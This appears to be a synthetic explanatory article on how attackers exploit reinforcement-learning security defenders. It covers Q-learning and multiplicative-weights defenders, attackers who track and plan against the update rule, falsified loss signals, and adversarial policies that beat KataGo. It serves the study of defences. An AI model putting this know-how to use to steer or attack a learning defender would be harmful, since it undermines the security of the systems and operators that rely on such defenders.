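# Attacks that exploit how a reinforcement-learning defender updates

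## Learning defenders and the concepts used to analyse them

A learning defender is a program that protects a system and revises its behaviour as attacks arrive. Many use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The program's update rule is the formula that determines how each new score changes its behaviour.

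Suppose a company has a database server and a public web server, but only enough security staff to guard one of them each day. An attack on the guarded server fails. The company loses 3 units from a break-in at the database and 1 unit from a break-in at the web server. Each morning the defender picks a server to guard, and each evening it feeds the day's loss into its update rule. An attacker who knows that rule and sees the same outcomes can run the same calculation. Before choosing a target, the attacker can work out how likely the defender would be to guard each server tomorrow after an attack on either one today.

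Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied a larger version of this situation in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. They model a network as a graph in which each edge is a step an attacker can take, such as from a front-end server to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges. After each attack, the defender multiplicatively increases the shares of the edges on the attacker's path, which leaves less for the others. The model lets the attacker see the exact current allocation, on the grounds that a security budget is not secret in the way a cryptographic key is.

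### Why defenders learn

Learning is useful when a defender doesn't know its vulnerabilities or what the attacker wants. Barth and colleagues studied a defender that had neither piece of information and discovered an edge in the network only when somebody attacked through it. They proved that the attacker's average profit against this defender approaches the average profit against the best fixed allocation chosen with full knowledge of the network. The result assumes that the defender can survive individual attacks and move money between edges at no cost.

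Attackers also change, and a defence that stays the same becomes less effective. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, measured this in a standard simulation of a company network. They trained new attackers against a frozen version of KEEP, a strong defender that had learned against two scripted attackers. With the original tools, the best of these attackers never disrupted the critical server. With a stealthier exploit, which monitoring caught 10% of the time instead of 95%, the attacker disrupted the server in 71% of time steps. The figure was 43% with a denial-of-service tool and 63% with both tools. Retraining KEEP against these attackers cut the disruption to 8% for the stealthy exploit and to zero in the other two cases.

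The same experiments tested a second defender, the winner of the public competition built on this simulation. An attacker trained against it disrupted the server in 66% of time steps using only the original set of tools. So a fixed defence can fail because the attacker's tools improved, or simply because the attacker had time to practise against it. The remedy was retraining in a simulator, though, which is quite different from continuing to learn during deployment.

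Other researchers are trying to train defenders in conditions closer to those of a real network. Simulators leave out login delays, actions that partly fail and ordinary user traffic, and programs that do well in them often do worse elsewhere. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trained a defender in an emulated network of eight hosts running real software, with a decision every five seconds. After three days of training, the defender lost about half as much per episode as two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Both attackers in the tests followed scripts, and the threat model explicitly excludes adversaries who learn against the defender.

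Much of the evidence that learning helps a defender comes from tests against opponents that don't respond to what the learner does. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) built a learning player for a game in which two sides contend for control of a resource such as a password. Their player knew nothing in advance about the opponent's timing and still usually did better than an older strategy that had this information, but the opponent never adjusted its timing in response to the learning player. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, argue for learning because defenders rarely have an accurate model of their own network, let alone of the attacker. They also warn that the learning process gives attackers another target.

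### Games, strategies and policies

Game theory describes the company's daily problem with a payoff matrix, which has a row for each action of one player and a column for each action of the other. Here the entries are the attacker's gains:

| | Guard database | Guard web server |
|---|---|---|
| Attack database | 0 | 3 |
| Attack web server | 1 | 0 |

If the company loses exactly what the attacker gains, the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the two players' payoffs may be related in any way. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, such as guarding the database with probability 3/4 and the web server with probability 1/4.

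Papers use different names for the two players. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses "optimizer" and "learner", and *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses "clairvoyant optimizer" for the first. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) uses "A-type" (strategically advanced) and "N-type" (naive), and *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) has a leader and a follower. In the security setting, the first player in each pair is the attacker, who knows the update rule of the second, the learner, and plans against it.

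In a repeated game, the players face the same matrix in every round. A stochastic game adds a state that carries over between rounds and the players' actions help to change. For example, an intruder who controls the web server in one round may find the database easier to reach in the next. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) models the defence of an IT system as a changing game in which the players observe only part of what is happening and may each have a wrong model of the situation. A stochastic game with a single decision-maker is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning.

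A policy is a player's way of choosing actions, possibly at random, given what the player currently observes. A policy is fixed if it no longer changes with experience. A learner keeps updating its policy, and the numbers that determine its next choice make up the learner state. Arslantas and colleagues treat the learner state as the state of a stochastic game, which lets an attacker who knows the update rule plan against the learner.

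### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps an estimate q(b) of what each action b pays. (In a game with several states it keeps a separate set of estimates for each state.) After playing b and receiving a payoff, the learner sets

q(b) := q(b) + α(payoff − q(b))

and leaves the estimates of its other actions alone. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new payoff. The learner then chooses its next action by the softmax formula,

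probability of b = exp(q(b)/τ) / Σ exp(q(b′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all its actions b′ and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a high temperature the learner picks almost evenly, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose both servers start with an estimate of 0, α is 0.2 and τ is 1. On the first day the learner guards the web server and the attacker hits the database, for a payoff of −3. The estimate for guarding the web server becomes 0 + 0.2 × (−3 − 0) = −0.6, and the estimate for the database stays at 0. The probability of guarding the database rises from 50% to 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%. At τ = 0.2, the same estimates would make it 95%. If the learner guards the database on the second day and the attacker hits the web server, the database estimate falls to −0.2 and the probability, at τ = 1, falls to 60%.

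Old experience fades under this rule. With α at 0.2, a payoff keeps about 11% of its original weight after ten more updates of the same action. The randomness in the learner's choices remains as long as τ stays fixed. If the attacker hit the database every day for years, the estimates would settle near 0 and −3, and the learner would still send its staff to the web server on about 5% of days.

### Regret and the rules that keep it low

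Regret compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by picking one action and sticking to it:

regret = (total payoff of the best single action in hindsight) − (total payoff of the learner).

Suppose the attacker hits the database on six days out of ten and the web server on four. A defender that always guarded the database would have lost 4 units, and one that always guarded the web server would have lost 18. A learner that lost 9 units did 5 worse than the better of these fixed choices, so its regret is 5, or 0.5 per day. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other player does. The Q-learner above is not a no-regret learner, because it never stops guarding the wrong server on 5% of days and so keeps losing about 0.14 extra units per day. A theorem about no-regret learners therefore does not automatically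 cover it.

Always taking the action with the highest total reward so far is not a no-regret rule either. Hartline shows that no-regret rules must randomize, because an opponent who can predict a deterministic rule's next action can give that action zero reward.

The best-known of them is multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights or Hedge. In Hartline's version, an action whose payoffs so far add up to U has weight (1 + ε)^(U/h), where h is the largest payoff possible in one round and ε is a learning rate. The learner plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, every success doubles an action's weight. If there are two actions, one with three successes and the other with one, their weights are 8 and 2, and the learner plays them with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the learner has k actions and tunes ε to the number of rounds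 T, its expected average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / T). For the two servers, whose payoffs span a range of 3, this bound is about 0.5 units per day over 100 days and 0.05 over 10,000.

These guarantees hold for any sequence of attacks, which is much of their appeal in security. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a defender who spreads protection over many targets. They prove that the defender can keep total regret growing only with √T, even when the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits all vary arbitrarily.

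The bound for multiplicative weights assumes full feedback, where the learner observes after each round the payoff that every action would have given. With bandit feedback, it observes only the payoff of the action it took. Exp3, the bandit version of multiplicative weights, estimates that action's payoff by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action, and sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. These estimates are noisy but correct on average.

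Multiplicative weights belongs to a family called Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, or FTRL. Write S(b) for the total payoff action b would have earned so far. In each round an FTRL learner plays the mixed strategy y that maximizes

η Σ S(b) y(b) − R(y),

where η is the step size and R, the regularizer, is a penalty that keeps the learner from putting everything on the current leader. When R(y) is Σ y(b) ln y(b), the solution is to play b with probability proportional to exp(η S(b)), and this is multiplicative weights in another notation. A squared penalty gives a different member of the family, one that can drop a poor action altogether, whereas multiplicative weights always leaves it some small probability. The exponential formula looks just like softmax, but it works on totals in which an old payoff counts as much as a new one. Deployed learners are often less tidy than the formula. They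 act on noisy scores and shrink the step size over time, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, point out.

Learning rules that choose actions by their total payoffs tend to be mean-based. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Deng and colleagues define a learner as mean-based if, whenever one action's total trails another's by more than γT, it plays the trailing action with probability at most γ. Here T is the number of rounds, and γ shrinks to zero as T grows. In a game of 1,000 rounds with γ = 0.05, an action more than 50 points behind has at most a 5% chance of being played. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both mean-based in their common forms. Anyone who tracks the totals can therefore predict such a learner's next move fairly well, except when two actions have similar totals. Q-learning with a fixed step size is not mean-based, since its estimates follow recent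 payoffs.

Swap regret is a stricter test. It measures how much more the learner would have earned if, for each action, it had played the best replacement in all the rounds where it chose that action. The company in the example now also has a mail server, where a break-in causes a loss of 1. On ten days the attacker hits the database while the learner is guarding it. On ten others the attacker hits the mail server while the learner guards the web server, for a total loss of 10. Guarding a single server for all twenty days would have lost at least 10, which is the loss from always guarding the database, so the regret is zero. But guarding the mail server on the days it guarded the web server would have avoided the whole loss, so the swap regret is 10. The example needs the third server because, as Deng and colleagues prove, a no-regret learner with only two actions also has vanishing average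 swap regret.

### Game value and Stackelberg value

To say how much an attacker gains from knowing the update rule, one needs a figure for what the attacker could get without it. In a zero-sum game that figure is the game value,

V = max over x of min over y of u(x, y),

where x and y are the mixed strategies of attacker and learner and u is the attacker's expected payoff. In the two-server game, an attacker who hits the database a quarter of the time expects 0.75 units per day whichever server the learner guards. A learner who guards the database three quarters of the time holds the attacker to 0.75 whichever server the attacker hits. Neither side can force anything better, so the value is 0.75.

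For general-sum games, the relevant quantity is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy to which the other side then best responds. Suppose the attacker can sell access to the web server for 2 units but access to the database for only 1, while the company's losses are unchanged. If the attacker hits the database with probability p, the company expects to lose 3p by leaving it open and 1 − p by leaving the web server open, so guarding the database is a best response as long as p is at least 1/4. At p = 1/4, the company guards the database and the attacker hits the web server three days out of four, earning an average of 1.5 units per day. The attacks on the database earn nothing, but they keep the company guarding it. In the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the attacker earns only 0.67 units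 per day.

At exactly 1/4, the learner is indifferent between the servers, and the definition breaks such ties in favour of the player who commits. An attacker can avoid relying on this rule by raising p slightly, with almost no loss. When the payoff matrix is known, an algorithm can compute the Stackelberg value in polynomial time, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the game value.

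In security games, the defender usually commits first, for instance to a randomized patrol schedule like the one at Los Angeles International Airport that Chen and colleagues cite, and the attacker observes it and responds. A learning defender reverses these roles, since the attacker can commit to a strategy and the defender adjusts to whatever it encounters.

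## Stating the threat, and how an updating policy differs from a fixed one

How much an attacker can gain from a learning defender depends on what the attacker knows, observes and can do. An assessor should answer the questions in the table before relying on any estimate of the damage. The middle column lists what Arslantas and colleagues assume about the attacker in their work on Q-learners.

| Question | Arslantas and colleagues | Other possibilities |
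|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker know the update rule? | Yes, the exact formula | It knows only the general method |
| Does it know the step size and temperature? | Yes | It estimates them from the defender's behaviour |
| Does it know the starting values? | Yes, all zero | It arrives after months of learning |
| Does it know the payoffs? | Yes, for both sides | It knows only its own |
| Does it see the defender's actions? | Yes, all of them | It sees only whether its own attacks succeed |
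| What can it do? | Make its own legal moves | Falsify signals, or remove some of the defender's options |
| What does it want, and by when? | The highest total payoff, with later rounds counting for less | A single break-in, or the most damage by a set date |

What the attacker knows and observes determines whether it can reproduce the learner state. In this model, the attacker keeps its own copy of the Q-values without ever reading the defender's memory. It starts from the same initial values and applies the update formula to every action and payoff, so its copy matches the defender's Q-values in every round. The attacker then uses the temperature to convert these values into the probabilities of the defender's next action.

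How much missing information harms the attacker's copy of the defender depends on the update rule. If the attacker has the wrong starting value for one action of a Q-learner, the error is multiplied by 1 − α each time the defender takes that action, because both estimates move the same fraction α of the way towards the same payoff. Under multiplicative weights, an error in the starting totals never shrinks, because the rule only adds to them.

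The attacker also needs the defender's payoffs for the copy. In a zero-sum game it can infer these from its own results, but in a general-sum game it may have to guess what a break-in costs the company. With two servers, the attacker can also infer which one the defender guarded, since an attack fails only on the guarded server. With three, a successful attack leaves two servers that the defender might have guarded.

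*Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) extends the Q-learning model to a stochastic game, in which the network's condition changes as the attacker compromises assets. The defender keeps separate estimates for each condition of the network, so the attacker has more to track, with 36 Q-values even for three assets. The attacker also needs to know how likely each attack is to succeed.

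### Moves, objectives and horizons

An attacker who can only make legal moves has limited influence on what the defender learns. In the two-server game, the defender loses at most 1 unit on any day it guards the database, so legal attacks can never push that action's estimate below −1. The estimate for guarding the web server likewise stays between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the defender will therefore guard the database with a probability between 27% and 95%, whatever legal moves the attacker makes. An attacker who can falsify signals doesn't face these limits. At α = 0.2, a single false report of a 100-unit loss would lower the database estimate from 0 to −20, and the defender would almost never guard the database.

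Some attackers can also take options away from the defender, for instance by disabling a tool it relies on. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an attacker to remove legal actions from a learning player in a six-card version of poker. The player lost 2.30 points per hand when the attacker could see its private card, 1.71 when the attacker saw only public information, and 0.98 when actions were removed at random. An attacker that can remove actions can therefore do a lot of damage without seeing everything, so an assessor should record what an attacker can do separately from what it can see.

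The horizon matters because an attacker may have to accept a lower payoff now to influence the defender, and benefit only later. Both papers by Arslantas and co-authors use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a payoff k rounds ahead by γ^k. At γ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments on networks, a payoff 20 rounds ahead is weighted by 36% and one 100 rounds ahead by less than 1%. An attacker who discounts this heavily will not spend months influencing the defender first, but an intruder who needs only one successful break-in at the database may be willing to, even if every earlier attack fails.

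### Full knowledge as a worst case

Few real attackers would have all the information in the middle column. Arslantas and colleagues assume it to set a benchmark for less capable attackers. An attacker can always ignore what it knows, so the best plan under full knowledge does at least as well as the best plan of a less informed attacker with the same moves and objective. In a zero-sum game, the fully informed attacker's best result is therefore also an upper bound on the defender's loss to the less informed one. This bound doesn't hold in a general-sum game, because a less informed attacker may do worse by its own objective and still cause more harm.

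The ceiling also requires the attacker to plan perfectly. If a simulated attacker has full knowledge but only approximates the best plan, its gain is a lower bound on the most an attacker could gain.

Full knowledge is somewhat plausible. Many defenders use update rules from published papers, often with the default settings of a public software library. If the defender is a commercial or open-source product, the attacker can run its own copy, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. A fresh copy would reveal the rule and the starting values, but not what the defender has learned from months of traffic on one company's network. The attacker has to watch or probe the defender to find that out. Arslantas and colleagues suggest learning the algorithm through reconnaissance and opponent modelling, which means fitting a model to the defender's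 observed behaviour. Their experiments simply give the attacker this knowledge, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to obtain.

### Attacking a fixed policy

Against a fixed policy y, the attacker has one problem to solve: find the action a with the highest expected payoff u(a, y). It can then repeat that action forever. Its gain per round above the game value V is

max over a of u(a, y) − V,

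which game theorists call the exploitability of the policy. A defender that always picks between the two servers with equal probability loses 1.5 units per day to an attacker who always hits the database. The game value is 0.75, so this policy has a standing weakness of 0.75 units per day. Over 100 days an attacker can gain 75 units from it on average, and no sequence of moves can extract more, because nothing the attacker does today changes the defender tomorrow.

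In a game like Go, nobody can calculate the best response, but an attacker can train a program to approximate it. Wang and colleagues did this against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass. They trained the attacking program on games against KataGo, whose network did not change between games. When the program looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

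In the first attack, the attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead), and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

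Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a different attack. The new program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, a search level at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the program still won 72% of 50 games.

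This program loses to amateurs, so it isn't winning by playing good Go. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the program's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the KataGo network of May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games against the same May 2023 network, with that network searching 4,096 positions per move.

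Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One defence alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. Each new version of KataGo mostly beat the attackers it had already met. The table shows how the repaired networks did against attackers trained specifically to beat them.

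| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine alternating rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the defender. The researchers also found a new kind of attack against the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. The repairs made the ring attack win less often and take more computation to relearn, but none of them removed the weakness.

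The remaining defence was to use a different kind of neural network. The project's page *Vision transformer* reports that the ring attack also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs. These programs all used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but the ring attack beat it too.

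Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes the two architectures (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2025). When the original attacking program played on from positions that already contained a ring, it succeeded in 23.9% of games against the mixed network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. But they didn't test the mixed network against a new attacker trained to beat it, and the earlier repairs failed that test.

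The KataGo project moved its training to transformer networks in August and September 2026. The attacks described above predate these networks, so it is an open question whether the new networks share the old weakness.

Fixed policies have also failed this way in games other than Go. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which a policy scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 with an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. The policy had learned to rely on both players moving around each other clockwise. An opponent can trivially ruin the score by refusing to collect any coins, so the method for training opponents was designed to find weaknesses like this one instead.

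None of the attackers in these experiments tried to influence how the defender would be retrained; each optimized only against the network it was playing. Their games still affected retraining, because in February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the attacking programs to the training data.

### Attacking a learner

When the defender updates after every round, each move by the attacker earns a payoff and also changes the policy the attacker will face next. In the two-server game, these two effects can conflict. Against the Q-learner from the earlier example, with α = 0.2 and τ = 1, hitting the database on the first day earns 1.5 units on average, and hitting the web server earns 0.5.

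If the attack on the database succeeds, though, the learner shifts to guarding it 65% of the time, and a second attack there is worth only 1.06 units. If the attacker instead hits the web server and succeeds, the probability of guarding the database falls to 45%, which raises the value of hitting the database tomorrow to 1.65 units. An attacker who maximizes today's payoff will choose the database, but one who plans ahead also has to consider how today's attack will change the defender's policy.

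Matching pennies isolates the effect of learning, because the natural fixed defence cannot be exploited. Both players choose heads or tails. The attacker wins 1 point if the choices differ and loses 1 point if they match, much like an attacker choosing between two equally valuable targets when the defender can guard only one. A defender that always picks heads or tails with equal probability loses nothing on average, because any choice by the attacker wins half the time and loses half the time.

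Now let the defender use multiplicative weights with full feedback, playing each action with probability proportional to exp(η S). Both totals S start at 0, so the defender also starts at 50/50. The attacker alternates between heads and tails.

In round 1 the attacker plays heads and earns 0 on average. Against heads, the defender would have earned 1 by playing heads and −1 by playing tails. The totals become S(heads) = 1 and S(tails) = −1.

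In round 2 the defender therefore plays heads with probability

e^η / (e^η + e^(−η)),

and tails otherwise. The attacker plays tails, which wins 1 point if the defender plays heads and loses 1 point if it plays tails. The attacker's expected payoff is

(e^η − e^(−η)) / (e^η + e^(−η)) = tanh(η).

Against tails, the defender would have earned −1 with heads and 1 with tails, so both totals return to 0. Round 3 then begins as round 1 did, and the attacker gains tanh(η) in every pair of rounds.

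With η = 0.1, the defender plays heads 55% of the time in round 2 and loses an average of tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.0997 points per pair of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, or 5,000 pairs, it loses about 498 points on average, while the frozen defender would lose nothing. For small η, tanh(η) is almost equal to η, so doubling η roughly doubles the loss. This is an instance of a more general law for zero-sum games. The result is compatible with the no-regret guarantee, which requires the defender to choose a smaller η when it expects to play more rounds.

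The attacker doesn't need to know η or the starting totals. Under full feedback, the totals depend only on the attacker's own moves, so it doesn't need to see the defender's moves either. If the totals start out unequal, the first pair of rounds still earns the attacker tanh(z + η) − tanh(z), where z is η times half the initial difference between the totals for heads and tails. This is positive for every z because tanh is increasing.

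More elaborate plans don't help either. An attacker who plays heads twice and then tails twice moves the defender further from an even mix, but loses points on the second heads. At η = 0.1 it earns 0.197 points in four rounds, compared with 0.199 from simple alternation. Keeping the update rule secret would therefore not have protected this defender. Most games are more complex, and in those the attacker's knowledge of the rule matters more.

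### When learning reduces the loss

Comparing the learner with a 50/50 defender puts the learner at a disadvantage, because that fixed policy happens to be optimal. If the fixed defender instead played heads 90% of the time, an attacker who always played tails would win an average of 0.8 points per round, or about 8,000 points over 10,000 rounds.

A multiplicative-weights defender that starts with the same bias, again with η = 0.1, moves to 50/50 after eleven rounds of tails. The attacker gains about 5.5 points during those rounds and can then go back to alternating, for a total of about 503 points over 10,000 rounds. Learning removes the bias, which was worth thousands of points to the attacker, but lets the attacker gain about 500 by alternating.

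Under alternation, the learner loses about 0.05 points per round, as much as a frozen defender that plays heads 52.5% of the time. So, against an attacker who exploits either defender fully, the frozen policy is better only if it is within 2.5 percentage points of 50/50. That is easy to achieve in matching pennies, but a company defending a real network rarely knows its ideal policy so precisely. The Go experiments show that even a program far above human strength can have a large weakness that its developers know about and still can't remove.

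## Turning the update rule into a planning problem

An attacker who can reproduce the learner's state can treat the defender as part of the environment and plan against it with standard methods. Arslantas and colleagues developed this approach first for Q-learners in a repeated game, and later for a Q-learner that defends a network.

### From a copy of the Q-values to a decision process

The attacker keeps its own copy of the defender's Q-values, called a tracker, which matches the defender's table in every round. The record of past moves keeps growing, but it affects the defender's next action only through the current Q-values. The attacker can therefore plan from those values alone.

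In a repeated game, the Q-values are the whole state of the planning problem. On a network, the attacker also has to know the situation s, meaning which assets it has already compromised. The state becomes the pair (s, q), where q is the defender's full table for all situations. The defender's update changes too, because a good defence now may lead to a better situation later. After taking action d in situation s and landing in situation s′, the defender sets

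q(s, d) := q(s, d) + α(payoff + γ max q(s′, ·) − q(s, d)),

where max q(s′, ·) is its highest estimate in the new situation.

Write P(d | s, q) for the softmax probability of the defender's action d, and r(s, u, d) for what the attacker earns from attack u. The attacker's expected payoff in the current round is

r(s, q, u) = Σ P(d | s, q) r(s, u, d),

summed over the defender's actions. The transition law has two random parts, the defender's choice of d and the network's response to both actions. With probability P(d | s, q) × p(s′ | s, u, d), the situation becomes s′ and the table becomes q′, which is q with the one entry updated.

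This is an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker has finitely many actions, the Q-values stay within fixed limits, and later payoffs count for less. Under these conditions, as Arslantas and colleagues note, a standard theorem guarantees an optimal stationary plan, a rule that assigns an attack to each pair (s, q) and never changes. The attacker doesn't even need to randomize, because a Q-learner reacts to past attacks but never tries to predict the next one. (With two rival attackers, the problem becomes a stochastic game between them, and each does have to worry about being predictable.)

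The value V(s, q) of a state is the most the attacker can expect to earn from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s, q) = max over u of [ r(s, q, u) + γ × expected value of V(s′, q′) ].

A greedy attack maximizes the first term. The second term is the attack's effect on the network and on the defender's later behaviour.

### Two servers, worked by hand

In this example, two servers, A and B, are equally valuable. The defender earns 1 if it guards the server under attack and 0 otherwise, and the attacker earns 1 for a break-in and 0 for a failure. Both α and τ are 0.5, and both estimates start at 0. There is only one situation, so the state is the pair (q(A), q(B)).

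In round 1 the defender guards each server with probability 0.5, and the attacker hits A. If the defender was guarding A, the attack fails and q(A) rises to 0.5. The defender will then guard A with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If the defender was guarding B, the attack succeeds. The defender's payoff of 0 matches its estimate for B, so the table doesn't change.

The attacker's tracker shows which branch the game has taken. The table below follows an attacker who always hits the server the defender is less likely to guard, choosing A in a tie.

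| Round | State (q(A), q(B)) | Chance of reaching it | Chance that the defender guards A | Attack | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.73 | B | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0) | 0.37 | 0.62 | B | 0.62 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.73 | B | 0.73 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |

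These payoffs, weighted by the chance of reaching each state, add up to 1.72 over three rounds. The attacker would earn 1.5 against a defender who always guards each server with probability 1/2.

To check that hitting B is right in state (0.5, 0) with two rounds left, the attacker compares expected totals. Hitting B earns 0.73 now and leads to a state worth 0.62 or 0.50, for a total of 1.32. Hitting A earns 0.27 now and leads to a state worth 0.82 if the defender then favors A even more, or 0.73 if the defender doesn't change, for a total of 1.06.

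So over three rounds the greedy attack is also the best plan, but a different objective can change that. Suppose a valuable file will be on server A in round 3 only, and the attacker cares about nothing else. This changes the payoffs but not the transition law. Working backwards, the attacker finds that it should attack B in rounds 1 and 2 whatever happens. The defender then guards B in round 3 with an average probability of 0.70, so the attack on A succeeds 70% of the time. It would succeed 30% of the time if the attacker had attacked A in the first two rounds. Attacking B first helps because each failed attack there raises the defender's estimate for guarding B, and only a successful guard can raise an estimate.

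### Solving the problem approximately

With three rounds and two servers, the attacker can list every branch. Over a long game, the Q-values can take so many values that the attacker needs an approximation.

The simplest method is to use a grid. Arslantas and colleagues divided the range of each Q-value into 100 equal intervals, treated all tables in the same cell as one state, and solved the resulting finite problem by dynamic programming. The grid has 10,000 cells for a defender with two actions and 100 million for one with four. For experiments with two learners, they reduced the grid to 20 intervals per value. The network defender's table has 36 entries, so a grid with 100 intervals per entry would have 10^72 cells.

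For the network, Arslantas and colleagues therefore used a neural network to estimate V. It takes the 36 Q-values as input and outputs nine values, one for each of the eight combinations of compromised assets and one for the end of the game. They trained it by approximate value iteration, which starts from a rough estimate of V, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a large sample of states, and fits the neural network to the results. The next sweep then uses the fitted neural network as its estimate. They ran 50 sweeps of five million samples each. The larger of their two neural networks had three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and the smaller had none, which makes it a linear formula.

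Each sweep extends the planning horizon by one round. With the paper's discount factor, γ = 0.95, payoffs more than 50 rounds ahead can still make up 7.7% of the largest possible total, so 50 sweeps account for most of that total but not all of it.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Both approximations rely on nearby tables having similar values. Arslantas and colleagues prove that V is Lipschitz continuous, which means its values at two tables differ by at most a constant times the distance between them.

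In the repeated game, take two tables whose entries have absolute differences that add up to x. Under softmax, their action probabilities differ in total by at most x√n/τ, where n is the number of defender actions. The attacker's expected payoff this round therefore differs by at most Rx√n/τ, where R is the largest payoff in absolute value. If both defenders take the same action, the update moves the same entry in both tables a fraction α of the way towards the same payoff, so the tables end up no further apart than before. The same argument then applies to each later round. Adding up all rounds with discounting gives a Lipschitz constant of √n R/(τ(1 − γ)²).

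A grid replaces each table with a nearby one, at a distance of at most Δ, and makes this substitution again in every round. The total error in V is therefore at most

Δ√n R / (τ(1 − γ)³).

The repeated-game experiments used γ = 0.8 and τ = 0.01. With two defender actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a grid of 100 intervals has Δ = 0.01, and the bound is 177. But the attacker can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total. Reducing the bound to 5% of that maximum would require about 70,000 intervals per Q-value, or five billion cells. The low temperature is a major reason the bound is so large. At τ = 0.01, if two actions have equal estimates, raising one by 0.01, the width of a single cell, increases the defender's probability of choosing that action from 50% to 73%.

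For the network, the same formula bounds the error ε of a single sweep, and Arslantas and colleagues show that after many sweeps the total error is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95, four defender actions and τ = 1, these become

ε ≤ 16,000 ΔR and total error ≤ 760ε ≈ 12 million ΔR,

where Δ is now the distance from any possible table to the nearest sampled one. The attacker's largest possible total is 20R. Even if Δ were 0.01, the bound for one sweep would be 160R and the final bound about 120,000R. For the final bound to fall below 20R, Δ would have to be under 0.000002, and five million samples can't cover a table of 36 numbers anywhere near that finely. The experiments also used τ = 0.5 and τ = 2, which double and halve these figures.

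The proof for the network also needs a small correction. Arslantas and colleagues reuse the proof from the repeated game, where an update never increases the distance between two tables. On a network, the defender's update copies part of the next situation's estimate into the current one, so two tables that differ by x in one entry can end up differing by x in that entry and by αγx in another. The argument still works if distance is defined as the largest difference in any single entry, which an update never increases. This changes the constant slightly, but the bound remains far too large to be informative.

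The theory guarantees that a fine enough approximation gets as close as desired to the best plan, but it gives no useful estimate of how close the published attacks came. The larger network's reported mean squared error, below 0.01, doesn't provide one either, because it measures how well the network matches the targets of one sweep, and those targets come from the previous sweep's estimate. The planned attacks did beat the greedy one in the network experiments, but a small gain over the greedy attack in such a simulation is weak evidence that a defender is safe.

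### Other update rules

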